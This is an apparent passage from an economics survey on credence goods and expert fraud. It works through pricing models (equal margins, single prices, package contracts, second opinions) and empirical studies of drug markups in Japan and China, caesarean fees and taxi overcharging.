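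These figures are simulations, since no reform removed the margin during the study. They also rely on average wholesale prices, although a large hospital may buy more cheaply than a small clinic. The published article, *Experts' agency problems* (Iizuka, 2007), puts more weight on the doctors' concern for their patients, concluding that doctors responded more to patients' out-of-pocket costs than to their own profits. *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (Iizuka, 2012), which studied brand-name drugs and their cheaper generic copies, found that doctors again responded to the difference in margins but often did not consider the patient's costs.

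The Japanese pricing rule itself makes the margins unequal. When Iizuka wrote, the government revised each retail price every two years, setting it to the last wholesale price plus a fixed percentage of the last retail price. If that percentage is 15 and the wholesale price stays at 80, the retail price settles at about 94 and the doctor earns 14. For a drug with a wholesale price of 800, he earns 141. The rule limits the margin as a share of the price, but the doctor still earns ten times as much by choosing the more expensive drug.

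Pharmacies now make many of these choices. In *Paying More at Fixed Prices*, Kakehi and Ibuka (2026) examine what happened after the authorities ordered Nichi-Iko, a major maker of generics, to suspend production in March 2021. Japanese pharmacies receive a bonus for dispensing a high share of generics, but the bonus is the same whether those generics are cheap or expensive. Patients who had been taking Nichi-Iko's products paid up to 21% more after the suspension. Some temporarily received brand-name drugs, but most of the increase came from a lasting switch to more expensive generics.

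This pattern fits the incentives, because the bonus gave pharmacies a reason to switch back from brand-name drugs to generics but no reason to choose a cheap generic over an expensive one. Kakehi and Ibuka calculate that an extra payment of about 60 yen for each affected prescription would save patients 197 yen. The competing products contain the same active ingredient at the same strength, so the study shows that incentives affect what patients pay but doesn't show that pharmacists give them the wrong medicine.

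### China's removal of drug markups

China provides the experiment that Iizuka could only simulate. Its hospitals used to mark up drugs by as much as 15% over the wholesale price. From 2009, the government gradually introduced a zero-markup policy, which required them to sell drugs at cost. In *Physician-Induced Demand*, Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021) used insurance claims from one county to compare small township health centres with the larger county hospitals, which the policy reached a few years later.

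Drug spending in the health centres fell by 47% relative to the hospitals. Abolishing a 15% markup lowers a drug's price by only 13%, so doctors must also have prescribed fewer drugs or cheaper ones. Fang and colleagues argue that patients cannot have caused this fall, because lower prices would, if anything, have led them to want more drugs. The doctors must therefore have been prescribing some drugs for profit before the markup was abolished.

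The patients did not save money, however. Spending on everything other than drugs rose by 32%, leaving total spending almost unchanged. The government had fixed the prices of these services, so doctors must have ordered more of them or chosen more expensive ones. Spending rose by about 35% on tests, beds and nursing, where doctors have the most discretion, and by only about 7% on medical materials.

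The policy equalized margins among drugs, at zero, but not between drugs and tests, and doctors moved to the services that still earned money. The model with two treatments leaves out this possibility because the expert has nothing else to sell. If a regulator corrects the prices of two treatments, the expert may switch to a more profitable third.

Studies of the policy in large cities found similar results. *Differential effect of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy on provider-induced demand* reports that 150 public hospitals in Shanghai spent less on drugs and more on medical services, examinations and tests, while costs per patient did not change. In Beijing, which adopted the policy in 2017, *The impact of zero markup drug policy on patients' healthcare utilization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in total hospital bills for patients with heart disease, kidney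 failure or lung cancer. Neither study had as good a comparison as the one between township centres and county hospitals.

The model in *The VIP Effect in Medicine* predicts that doctors respond more strongly to financial incentives when the patient is not a medical insider, has no close ties to them and holds no high rank. The paper tests this prediction on hospital claims from the Chinese reform. If the prediction is right, the average response understates how much doctors change their treatment of patients without connections.

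### A field audit with a known right answer

Hospital records show which treatment a doctor gave, but seldom whether it was the right one. Researchers can avoid this problem by posing as clients whose needs they already know, as in the garage audit described earlier. An audit of taxis in Athens, which Kerschbamer and Sutter describe in their survey, measured both overtreatment and overcharging more precisely.

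Researchers took 348 taxi rides in sets of three. In each set, three passengers made the same trip in separate taxis at almost the same time. One only named the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. GPS devices recorded each route, and the researchers used the shortest of the three as the benchmark. They could also check each bill, because the same official tariff applied throughout Greece.

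Drivers took both kinds of newcomer on longer routes than the local passenger, with detours of about 5% of the average trip. They overcharged the English speakers in 23% of rides and the Greek speakers in 6%, presumably because they expected foreigners not to know the tariff. Overcharging added about €3 to the bill, and detours less than €1.

The drivers kept the whole fare and were unlikely to meet the same passenger again, yet they charged 77% of the foreigners correctly. The audit shows that drivers cheat more when the passenger knows less, but it does not show how they respond to margins, since every passenger faced the same tariff.

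### Why equal pay may not lead to correct treatment

Unequal margins influence what experts sell, though the effect is often small. This does not show that equal margins would lead them to sell the right thing. For example, a fall in caesareans is good for patients only if the operations doctors no longer perform were unnecessary.

The results from Lombardy are encouraging. Barili and colleagues used the risk factors in each woman's medical record to predict how likely she was to have a caesarean, and called the operation inappropriate if the probability was below 0.6. After the reform, inappropriate caesareans fell by 5% while appropriate ones did not change. However, over the periods before and after the reform combined, about 14 births in 100 were inappropriate caesareans by this measure, and equal fees removed less than one of those 14. The measure is also imperfect because it compares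 each decision with what doctors usually do, and a doctor may have had a good reason for operating that is missing from the record.

Alexander reaches the opposite conclusion about American women on Medicaid. When the extra payment for a caesarean rose, fewer of their infants died, and the improvement was largest in high-risk pregnancies. These women had fewer first caesareans than privately insured women, although their pregnancies were riskier on many measures. Alexander infers that they may have been receiving too few caesareans and that equal fees would lead to more deaths. The data don't cover the mothers' health, so Alexander cannot weigh the benefit to infants against any harm to the women.

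The results from Minnesota are also mixed. According to *Cesarean birth and maternal morbidity among Black women and White women*, caesareans fell after the state introduced a single payment, with a larger decline among Black women than among White women. Severe bleeding after birth became more common in both groups, again with a larger increase among Black women.

None of these findings refutes the lemma, because equal fees are not the same as equal margins. If a caesarean takes a doctor more effort, equal fees give him a reason to avoid it, and the theory predicts too few operations. If it saves him time, he still has a reason to perform too many. Barili and colleagues note that doctors can schedule caesareans and complete them more quickly, which may be why the effect in Lombardy faded. Margins may also have been equal, with doctors choosing wrongly for other reasons, such as habit or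 fear of a lawsuit. None of these studies measured both the costs and the right treatment, so they cannot settle whether the lemma holds.

### What a regulator needs to know

In the model, a regulator can make margins equal without knowing much about clients. The rule p1 − c1 = p2 − c2 is the same as

p2 − p1 = c2 − c1,

so the price difference must match the extra cost of the serious treatment, which is 40 in the running example. The regulator does not need to know how common serious problems are or exactly how much harm they do. Even an error about the level of costs does little damage if it affects both treatments equally. If the regulator believes that the costs are 25 and 65 and allows a margin of 10, the prices will be 35 and 75. The expert's true margin is then 15 on each, and he still has no reason to lie.

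An error in the cost difference is more serious. For example, the same percentage markup on both treatments gives the more expensive one a larger margin. A markup of 50% on costs of 20 and 60 gives prices of 30 and 90, with margins of 10 and 30. The old Chinese markup had this flaw, as does the Japanese pricing rule. A single fee for both treatments gives equal margins only if the treatments cost the same.

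The regulator must also decide whose costs to count. A caesarean may take a doctor no more effort than a vaginal delivery, but the hospital must provide an operating theatre, an anaesthetist and supplies. The same fee difference can therefore be too large for a doctor who receives it personally and too small for a hospital. In Lombardy, the hospital received the fee and the doctors earned a salary, so the effect also depended on how far managers influenced medical decisions. Barili and colleagues point out that the caesarean fee was higher before the reform, but the operation was not necessarily more profitable.

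Official tariffs are usually based on average costs, so they can make margins equal for a typical hospital while leaving them unequal for many others. Costs also change between price revisions. In Japan, a drug maker can widen the doctor's margin by lowering its wholesale price, because the retail price stays the same until the next revision.

Some experts will stay honest despite small errors in the prices. If an expert lies only when it earns him more than 1 extra, he stays honest at prices of 39 and 80, and the client gains 22.8 instead of 3.7. The modest response to fees in the childbirth studies suggests that many doctors have some of this tolerance. A regulator who relies on it still needs a reasonable estimate of the cost difference, and the experts whose prices depend on that estimate are often the people best placed to supply it.

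## When the margin itself is hard to know

The margins that keep a mechanic honest are calculated from the value of everything he gives up when he does one repair instead of another, not just from the spending on parts and wages in the garage's accounts. That value changes with the number of cars waiting, and often only the mechanic knows it.

### Busy and idle experts

Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* models experts with limited working hours. Once an expert has opened his workshop, he cannot sell his hours elsewhere, so an hour costs him nothing unless another client would have paid for it. He charges separately for a diagnosis and for any repair that follows. The client can verify what the expert did but learns little from the result, because a car in good condition sometimes fails and one in bad condition sometimes keeps running.

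The running example fits this model if the minor treatment takes two hours and the serious one six. The costs of 20 and 60 are then what the mechanic could have earned in another job at 10 an hour. An honest mechanic spends 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 hours on the average car, so he can serve 15 cars in a 42-hour week. Clients commit to accepting his recommendation.

Suppose many more than 15 cars are waiting and he posts the equal-margin prices of 62 and 102. He earns 31 an hour on the minor treatment and 17 an hour on the serious one. He would take in 1,050 a week by treating 15 cars honestly, but 1,302 by giving 21 cars the minor treatment. He therefore undertreats, even though his margins over the costs of 20 and 60 are equal.

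The temptation disappears only if he earns the same per hour on both treatments. Emons calls such prices *equal compensation prices*. The serious treatment takes three times as long, so it must cost three times as much. At 50 and 150, the mechanic takes in 1,050 whether he treats 15 cars honestly, gives 21 cars the minor treatment or gives seven the serious one. The client still pays 70 on average for honest service.

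In a quiet week, only five cars arrive, one of them with a serious problem. Honest work takes 14 hours, and he has no other use for the remaining 28. If he charges 50 for the minor treatment and 150 for the serious one, each needless serious treatment brings in an extra 100 and takes four more hours, which he has to spare. He therefore gives all five cars the serious treatment and takes in 750 instead of 350. He is honest only if the longer job earns him nothing extra, for example if he charges 70 for either treatment.

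| Prices | More cars than he can serve | Exactly 15 cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 and 102 | always minor | the treatment that fits | always serious |
| 50 and 150 | the treatment that fits | the treatment that fits | always serious |
| 70 and 70 | always minor | the treatment that fits | the treatment that fits |

With exactly 15 cars, he has no sixteenth car to fill the time he would save by undertreating, and no spare hours for needless work. He is therefore honest whenever the price of the serious treatment is between one and three times that of the minor one.

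The equal-margin rule still holds if cost means the value of the hours a treatment uses. The busy mechanic's time is worth 25 an hour, so the treatments cost him 50 and 150 and both margins are zero. For the idle mechanic, both treatments cost nothing, so both margins are 70. The equal compensation prices of 50 and 150 are also an equal percentage markup, since each is 2.5 times the original cost. Such a markup gives an expert with spare time a reason to overtreat, but it is the honest choice for a fully booked expert who sells only his time.

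However, the client must know how busy the expert is. Emons lets clients see the prices and the number of active experts, from which they can work out each expert's incentives. A driver who leaves her car at a garage doesn't have this information. Emons also assumes there are so many clients that the share with a bad car is certain. With only 15 cars, the mechanic may find two serious problems in a week instead of three. That leaves him four free hours, exactly enough to replace one minor treatment with a serious one.

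Honest treatment also does not guarantee the right number of experts. In the equilibrium that Emons studies most closely, each expert decides at random whether to open a workshop, so there may be too few experts or one too many. In another equilibrium, exactly the right number open and keep the whole surplus, and a regulator might bring this about through licensing. The results also require that the work fully occupy a whole number of experts. If there is enough work for seven and a half experts, eight experts have time to spare and undercut one another. But once prices reach zero, any of them can raise his price and still keep the clients the other seven have no time to serve, so no set of prices is stable.

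A single expert can sometimes reassure clients by limiting his capacity. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a later model by Emons in which a monopolist visibly installs just enough capacity to treat everyone honestly. Clients trust him even if they cannot verify the treatment, because he has no more profitable use for that capacity than honest treatment. If they can observe neither the capacity nor the treatment, trade breaks down.

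A taxi driver's costs change with demand, as a mechanic's do. A detour costs him part of the next fare at busy times and almost nothing at quiet times. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that if the tariff cannot change during the day, the driver should earn nothing extra for a longer route, which amounts to a fixed price for the trip. A fixed price would tempt a busy mechanic to undertreat, but a taxi passenger pays only on arrival, so a driver who left her halfway would lose the fare. No single price could cover every destination, but many cities have fixed fares to and from the airport.

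### Costs that only the expert knows

Even a client who can see the queue may not know how skilled the mechanic is or how long a repair takes him. Li and Ouyang (2016) point out in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* that the equal-margin rule then no longer leads to efficient treatment. Prices that equalise one expert's margins give unequal margins to another whose costs differ.

Suppose the serious treatment costs half the garages in a town 60 to provide and the other half 75. At prices of 40 and 80, the low-cost garages have a margin of 20 on each treatment. The high-cost garages earn 20 on the minor treatment and 5 on the serious one, so they sell everyone the minor treatment. Prices of 40 and 95 make the high-cost garages honest, but the low-cost ones then earn 35 on the serious treatment and sell it to everyone. If all garages post 40 and 95, a committed client pays 51 on average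 at a high-cost garage and 95 at a low-cost one. She cannot tell them apart, so she expects to pay 73. This is more than her expected loss of 70, so she stays at home.

In a later version of *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2022) ask whether verifiability still helps when only the expert knows his costs. A single expert is liable for curing the problem, and the client may refuse his recommendation. In their numerical example, the client loses 1 if a minor problem goes untreated and 5 if a serious one does, and the problem is serious with probability 0.4. Without treatment, the client therefore expects to lose 2.6. The minor treatment costs the expert nothing, while the serious one costs a low-cost expert 3 and a high-cost expert 3.6. Because the serious treatment costs more than 2.6 in either case, the expert cannot charge one price for both treatments.

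With liability alone, the expert can cure a minor problem at no cost to himself and bill for the serious treatment. He posts a price of 1 for the minor treatment and 5 for the serious one. The client keeps him honest by accepting the higher price only one time in five, so he expects to earn 1 from a minor problem whether or not he lies. He tells the truth, but four in five serious problems remain uncured. It makes no difference whether she knows his costs, because he would not perform the serious treatment if he lied about a minor problem.

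When the client can verify which treatment she received, lying is expensive because the expert must perform the treatment he bills for. If she also knew his costs, a low-cost expert could charge 1 and 4 for the two treatments, and a high-cost expert could charge 1 and 4.6. Each would earn a margin of 1 on both treatments, so she could safely accept every recommendation.

When only the expert knows his costs, these lists no longer work. A low-cost expert would copy the list with 4.6 and recommend the serious treatment to everyone, which would raise his profit from 1 to 1.6. Nor can both types of expert post 1 and 4. A high-cost expert would then earn 0.4 on a serious problem and 0.76 on average. If he posted 1 and 5 instead, the client would accept the serious treatment half the time even if she took him for a low-cost expert. He would earn

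0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × (5 − 3.6) = 0.88,

so he would abandon the lower price.

The outcome depends on how common low-cost experts are. If they make up less than about 7% of experts, both types charge 1 and 4.6. The low-cost experts overtreat every client with a minor problem, but the client meets one so rarely that she always accepts the recommended treatment. If low-cost experts are more common, both types charge 1 and 5 and tell the truth, and the client refuses the serious treatment half the time. The table gives the average loss per client, which is the cost of treatment plus the harm from uncured problems.

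| Share of low-cost experts | Correct treatment for everyone | Liability alone | Liability and verifiability | What goes wrong with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.52 | low-cost experts overtreat |
| 50% | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.66 | half of serious problems remain uncured |

Li and colleagues prove that adding verifiability to liability always reduces the loss in their model. Verifiability may introduce overtreatment, but clients then accept the serious treatment more often, and the extra cures are worth more than the waste. The model has many equilibria, and this comparison uses the one that is best for the experts.

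Telling clients more about experts' costs may also do harm. If clients knew the costs in this example, some equilibria would produce a loss of 1.6, more than the 1.52 in the first row. But the honest equal-margin equilibrium would also exist, with a loss of only 1.43, so the disclosure would do harm only if the players ended up in a bad equilibrium.

Redefining cost doesn't fix the rule here. Each expert has a correct equal-margin list, but the client can't recognise it, and an expert with lower costs can profit by copying the list of one with higher costs. The failure doesn't depend on liability either. According to Li and colleagues, a 2016 model by Hilger assumes committed clients and no liability, and it also has equilibria in which experts with private costs mistreat clients, even though clients can verify the treatment.

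### When a careful diagnosis costs effort

In Emons's model, diagnosis takes time, and the client can verify that it took place. But a patient can see only that her doctor examined her, not how hard he thought about the result. Suppose a careful diagnosis costs the expert 3 in effort that the client cannot observe. At prices of 30 and 70, he earns 10 from either treatment if he guesses which one the client needs and only 7 if he diagnoses her first, so he guesses.

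A separate fee for the diagnosis would not help, because the expert could collect it after a glance. Unequal margins would not help either. If he diagnoses honestly, he earns an average of the two margins, less the cost of his effort. He would earn more by selling everyone the treatment with the larger margin without diagnosing anyone. As long as his pay depends only on which treatment he sells, no price list can make him diagnose carefully.

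*Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) examines whether competing experts could solve this problem. According to *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2018), all services in that model cost the same and nobody can observe whether a service worked. Experts therefore gain nothing by recommending the wrong service, and the only difficulty is getting them to find the right one.

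The client can learn something about an expert's effort by asking another expert. If ten services are equally likely to be the right one, an expert who guesses will agree with a careful colleague only one time in ten. But experts also need a financial reason to make the effort, and price competition reduces the profit from the sale that good advice might win. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that the market outcome is worse than even the best one achievable when effort is hidden, and that price controls that limit competition increase welfare.

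In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's market, diagnosis was free, so competition could push equal margins to zero without making anyone dishonest. Here the size of the margin matters too, because a zero margin leaves nothing to pay for the diagnosis. The problem gets worse if the client can take a careful expert's advice and buy the treatment from a discounter, a case Dulleck and Kerschbamer have studied separately.

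*Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets* (2024) finds that when experts become better at identifying minor problems, they may also fraudulently recommend the serious treatment more often, which can cancel the benefit of better diagnosis.

### Charging for the whole course of treatment

Bester and Dahm propose a payment scheme that makes mistakes expensive for the expert. In their model, a client whose minor treatment fails can come back for the serious one. If a court could verify the failure, the contract could make the expert bear its full cost. They consider the harder case in which only the client knows whether the treatment worked, as with pain, so payment can depend only on what she reports.

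Ordinary equal margins fail here as well, because they cover the expert's cost of any second treatment, so he loses nothing by guessing. Bester and Dahm instead equalise the margins over the costs he would expect if he treated the client without a diagnosis. If he tries the minor treatment first, he spends 20 and has a 20% chance of spending another 60, for an expected cost of 32. With a margin of 10, he charges 42 for this package and 70 for the serious treatment. The client pays 42 whether or not she needs the second treatment, so she has no reason to lie about the result of the first.

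| What the expert does | Profit at 30 and 70, follow-up charged at cost | Profit at 42 and 70, follow-up included |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the serious treatment | 10 | 10 |
| Tries the minor treatment first on everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Makes a careful diagnosis costing 3 | 7 | 16.6 |

The package works like insurance. Its price includes 12 for a possible second treatment, and the expert keeps this money when the first one succeeds. A careful diagnosis lets him sell the package only to clients who will not need the second treatment.

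These prices also make it unnecessary to assume that an indifferent expert is honest, because he strictly prefers the right treatment once he knows the problem. If it is minor, he earns 22 from the package and 10 from the serious treatment. If it is serious, he would lose 38 on the package. Small pricing errors do little damage, because with the package at 42, he still diagnoses carefully if the serious treatment is priced anywhere between 37 and about 78. In *Drugs, Showrooms and Financial Products*, Bardey, Gromb and colleagues (2016) also find a range of workable prices for sellers who advise buyers on which of two goods fits them best, since those sellers gather and reveal information as long as the profits on the two goods are close enough.

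The expert must choose the treatment. If the client could choose, one with a serious problem would ask for the package at 42, which guarantees a cure for less than the 70 the expert charges for the serious treatment. Bester and Dahm rule this out by assuming commitment.

The method also depends on how much harm a delay does. Let δ be the weight that both parties give to costs and benefits in the second period, from 0 to 1, and let σ be the probability that the diagnosis is correct. The most costly diagnosis that any contract of this kind can induce has a cost of

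q(1 − q)(2σ − 1)δc2.

If delay does no harm (δ = 1) and the diagnosis is always correct (σ = 1), the limit is 9.6. A diagnosis is then worth only 4, because it only spares one client in five a useless minor treatment that costs 20. The incentive is therefore more than sufficient. If the diagnosis is right only 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 7.7.

If δ is 0.5, a perfect diagnosis is worth 13, because it also prevents a harmful delay. But the limit falls to 4.8, so no contract can induce a diagnosis that costs, say, 8, even though it would be worthwhile. Paying the expert less when the client reports a failure would punish mistakes more severely, but the client would then report a failure even after a cure, in order to pay less. Bester and Dahm prove that in their model contracts can secure every worthwhile diagnosis only if delay does no harm.

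Their results support paying hospitals by the case rather than for each treatment. They cite a 2012 proposal for Medicare to pay a single price for an operation and all related care over 90 days, including any return to hospital. A regulator who reimbursed the cost of each treatment and added an equal margin would encourage doctors to report honestly what they already knew but give them no reason to find out more.

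### Paying one expert to diagnose and another to treat

If two experts can share the work at no extra cost, Bester and Dahm's contracts achieve the best outcome at every δ. One expert diagnoses the client and chooses the treatment, and the other carries it out. Adapted to the running example with δ = 0.5, the payments could be as follows.

| What happens | Diagnosing expert receives | Treating expert receives | Client pays |
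|---|---|---|---|
| Serious treatment at once | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Minor treatment succeeds | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Minor treatment fails, serious one follows | −55 | 125 | 70 |

The client always pays 70, so she gains nothing by lying about the result. The diagnosing expert bears the full cost of a wrong decision, including the harm from the delay. If he gives everyone the serious treatment, he earns 10, and if he tries the minor treatment first on everyone, he earns 29. A perfect diagnosis earns him 42 before the cost of his effort. He therefore makes one whenever it costs less than the 13 it is worth.

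The money the diagnosing expert loses after a mistake goes to the treating expert, who receives 75 more than his costs. The two could secretly agree to share this money, and they would then behave like a single expert. Bester and Dahm assume that they cannot make such an agreement. The diagnosing expert must also be able to pay the penalty of 55.

By contrast, the market in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model remains inefficient even when one expert diagnoses and another treats. Separating the two jobs also helps little when they overlap, as when a mechanic has to open a gearbox to find the fault.

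## Hidden work, differing clients and second opinions

Equal margins keep an expert honest only if the client can verify what he did. If she can't, then at prices of 62 and 102 he could treat a minor problem, charge her 102, and earn 82 instead of 42. When clients cannot verify the work, or when they differ, other price lists replace equal margins.

### One price for both treatments

Suppose the expert is liable for curing the problem, but the client cannot tell which treatment he used. He has no reason to overtreat her and cannot undertreat her, but he will bill every client the higher of his two prices. Clients therefore ignore the lower price, and in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's second lemma, experts charge one price for both treatments.

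In the running example, a single expert facing committed clients charges 70, the client's expected loss. He earns 50 on a minor problem and 10 on a serious one. His average profit is 42, the same as with equal margins and verifiable work. Competition pushes the price down to the average cost of 28. Experts then earn 8 on each minor problem and lose 32 on each serious one. They accept those losses only because, in the model, they must treat everyone they diagnose. If they could turn clients away after the diagnosis, the price would fall only to 60, the cost of the serious treatment.

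At a single price of 70, the client gets the right treatment but no advice. If the expert told her that her problem was minor, she would refuse to pay more than 50, so he does not tell her the diagnosis. Without it, she is willing to pay 70 even if she is free to refuse. He then earns the full 42, and she gains nothing. When she can verify the treatment and refuse it, he earns 30 and she can gain up to 12.

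Dulleck and Kerschbamer see an example of single pricing in American health maintenance organizations, which treat their members for a fixed fee. Such an organization gains by choosing the cheapest treatment that works, but it gains more by choosing an even cheaper one that doesn't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that these organizations have sometimes obtained relief from liability, which may explain complaints that they undertreat.

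A single price also works like insurance, so it weakens the client's reason to take care. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find this problem in a 1995 model by Curtis Taylor, in which the owner of a durable good can make later repairs more expensive to carry out by neglecting its maintenance. If she pays the same price for every repair, she has little reason to maintain the good. Taylor's remedies are to set the price after the expert has seen how well she looked after it, or to sign a contract covering several periods. If she could verify the repair, equal-margin prices would also help, because she would pay more for a bigger repair.

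### When the expert is liable and the client can verify

With both protections, the expert can neither undertreat nor overcharge. He can still overtreat, but he gains from this only if the serious treatment has the larger margin. Lemma 3 therefore requires only that

p2 − c2 ≤ p1 − c1.

Equal margins are now the upper limit of a range. A single expert can charge committed clients 62 and 102 for the two treatments, 70 for either, or any pair of prices in between that costs the client 70 on average.

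Liability makes small pricing errors less harmful. At imposed prices of 40 and 79, an expert who is not liable gives everyone the minor treatment, while a liable expert treats everyone correctly and a committed client gains 22.2. Setting the price of the serious treatment too high is still harmful, so a regulator who is unsure of the costs should err towards a lower price.

| What protects the client | Prices that lead to correct treatment | What a single expert charges | What competing experts charge |
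|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | equal margins | 62 and 102 | 20 and 60 |
| Liability | one price for both treatments | 70 | 28 |
| Both | serious margin no larger than the minor one | from 62 and 102 to 70 and 70, for example | from 20 and 60 to 28 and 28, for example |
| Neither | none | 40, always the minor treatment | 20, always the minor treatment |

In the last row, the market survives because the minor treatment is worth 40 on average and costs only 20.

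Dulleck and Kerschbamer raise an objection to their own result. Many drivers fear that a garage will sell them a new engine when they need only a fuse, even if they can see the engine and would refuse to pay for a car that doesn't run. According to Lemma 3, prices should adjust until the garage earns at least as much on the fuse as on the engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that customers would tolerate this, and expect them to punish such a markup on a fuse with "malicious gossip". The running example has the same problem, because the minor treatment's price of 62 is more than three times its cost, while the serious treatment's price of 102 is only 1.7 times its cost. They advise choosing an expert with a long queue, because a busy expert's honest prices include a larger margin on the engine.

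### Clients who differ in risk

So far, every client has had the same probability q of a serious problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also consider clients who differ in this risk, for example because some cars are older than others. Each client knows her own q, while the expert knows only how risks are distributed. There is one expert, clients are committed and can verify the treatment, and both problems do the same harm.

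Suppose the harm is 100, the treatments cost 20 and 60 as before, and clients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the expert can post only one price list, he still chooses equal margins. With a margin of m, a client with risk q expects to pay 20 + m + 40q, so riskier clients expect to pay more. At prices of 60 and 100, even a client who is certain to have a serious problem is willing to come. The expert earns 40 on every client, and a higher margin would drive away enough high-risk clients to reduce his total profit.

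If the harm is only 80, he earns more by giving up some clients. He charges 50 and 90, and clients with a risk above 0.75 stay away, although treating any of them would create a surplus of at least 20 (Lemma 4). The advice is honest, and the inefficiency is the familiar result of a monopolist pricing some buyers out of the market.

Lemma 5 lets him post two lists and have each client choose one. When the harm is 100, he proceeds as follows:

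1. He raises the prices on his equal-margin list to 80 and 120. A client who chooses this list gets an honest diagnosis and expects to pay 80 + 40q.
2. He adds a second list with prices of 50 and 100. Its margins are 30 and 40, so he gives the serious treatment to everyone who chooses it. Clients work this out and expect to pay 100 whatever their risk.
3. A client with a risk below 0.5 expects to pay less than 100 on the first list, so she chooses that one. A client with a risk above 0.5 chooses the second.

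The expert now earns 60 on half of his clients and 40 on the other half, an average of 50.

The expert would earn more from high-risk clients if he could offer them an honest diagnosis at a lower margin, but low-risk clients would then choose that offer too. He deters them by selling the serious treatment at 100 without a diagnosis. A client with a risk of 0.1 expects to pay 84 on the honest list, so she has little reason to pay 100 for a treatment she probably doesn't need. A client with a risk of 0.9 expects to pay 116 on the honest list, so she saves money by paying 100. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe this as price discrimination through the quality of advice.

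| Harm from either problem | Lists | Who gets an honest diagnosis | Expert's profit | Client value | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 and 100 | everyone | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 and 120, or serious at 100 | risk below 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 80 | 50 and 90 | risk below 0.75; the rest stay away | 22.5 | 11.25 | 33.75 |
| 80 | 60 and 100, or serious at 80 | risk below 0.5 | 30 | 5 | 35 |

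In both cases, the second list raises his profit and lowers the average client's gain. Its effect on total surplus depends on whom he was serving before. It only adds unnecessary treatments if everyone already received honest treatment, but if some clients stayed away, it brings them in, and in this example serving them adds slightly more surplus than the unnecessary treatments waste.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that probably no industry works exactly like this, but they see a resemblance in computer sales, where some manufacturers sell a few models cheaply through warehouses and a full range through specialist dealers who give advice. They also report that if clients differ in how much they value a cure instead of in their risk, some are undertreated and none overtreated. Both kinds of mistreatment disappear when experts without capacity limits compete on price, because each treatment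 then sells at cost.

### Why cheap second opinions break the single price

When the work is hidden, clients with minor problems subsidise those with serious ones. At the competitive price of 28, a client with a minor problem pays 8 more than her treatment costs and would save money at a garage that did only minor repairs. Such a garage cannot attract clients who are committed to the first expert they visit, but if clients can switch at little cost, the single price cannot last.

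Suppose each visit to an expert costs the client 10, and all experts charge 28 for any cure. A newcomer offers the minor treatment for 25 and sets such a high price for the serious one that everyone would refuse it. He has no reason to lie. Liability prevents him from selling the minor treatment to a client with a serious problem, and if he called a minor problem serious, he would lose the sale. A client who visits him first expects to spend

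10 + 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (10 + 28) = 37.6,

which is less than the 38 she would spend by going straight to one of the others. The newcomer gets every first visit. The other experts see only clients with serious problems, on whom they lose 32 each, so they have to raise their price to 60.

Wolinsky's *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993) showed that clients' search for second opinions can lead experts to specialise in this way. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version (Lemma 7), some experts sell the minor treatment at 20 and price the serious one too high for clients to buy, while others charge 60 for either treatment. Clients visit a cheap expert first and go to an expensive one only if the cheap expert tells them their problem is serious. There must be at least two experts of each kind for competition to keep both prices at cost.

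No expert overcharges or mistreats clients in this equilibrium. The waste comes from the second visit that one client in five has to make. Clients spend 40 on average, 2 more than they would if all experts charged the single price.

Specialisation requires that the cost of a visit, d, satisfy

d < (1 − q)(c2 − c1),

which is 32 in the running example. If d is higher, a newcomer who sells only minor treatments would have to price them below cost to make the risk of a second visit worthwhile. The waste per client is q × d, so it is largest when d is just below the limit, where it exceeds 6.

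If clients can verify the treatment, experts do not need to specialise. Competition then leads them all to charge 20 and 60, and a client gains nothing from a second opinion. Hidden work and easy search together cause the problem. Wolinsky's example is car repair, where backyard garages handle small jobs and certified dealers offer the full range.

Wolinsky (1994), in *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods*, finds that fraud persists despite intense competition and that the cheaper services sell above cost. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, this result depends on experts and clients bargaining over prices, so an expert cannot win clients by committing to a low price in advance.

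### Overcharging under the threat of refusal

Other equilibria involve some lying. In 1987, Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter studied experts who sometimes exaggerate and clients who sometimes go elsewhere when they hear bad news. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduce this behaviour in their own model when experts are liable and their work is hidden.

Suppose every expert charges 40 for the minor treatment and 60 for the serious one, and a visit costs 7.5. Experts always report serious problems truthfully but call a quarter of minor problems serious. A client who hears "serious" on her first visit accepts three times in seven and otherwise sees another expert, whose recommendation she always accepts.

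Both sides are indifferent, which is why they are willing to mix:

- A client who hears "serious" has an even chance of a minor problem. If it is minor, the next expert will say so three times in four. A second visit therefore has a 37.5% chance of saving her 20, which is worth exactly the 7.5 it costs.
- An expert who finds a minor problem earns 20 for certain if he admits it. If he calls it serious, he performs the minor treatment, bills for the serious one and earns 40, but only half of his clients accept. One in eight of those with a minor problem is on her second visit and accepts for certain, while the others accept three times in seven.

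Every client who accepts gets the right treatment, so the only waste comes from second visits.

This equilibrium requires prices that experts cannot change freely. Otherwise, one expert could specialise in honest minor repairs by setting the price of the serious treatment too high for any client to accept. He could charge 43 for the minor treatment, 3 more than his rivals, and clients would still visit him first because he would have no reason to lie. They would then spend 55.4 on average instead of 55.5. Occasional overcharging is therefore more plausible where an outside body fixes the prices.

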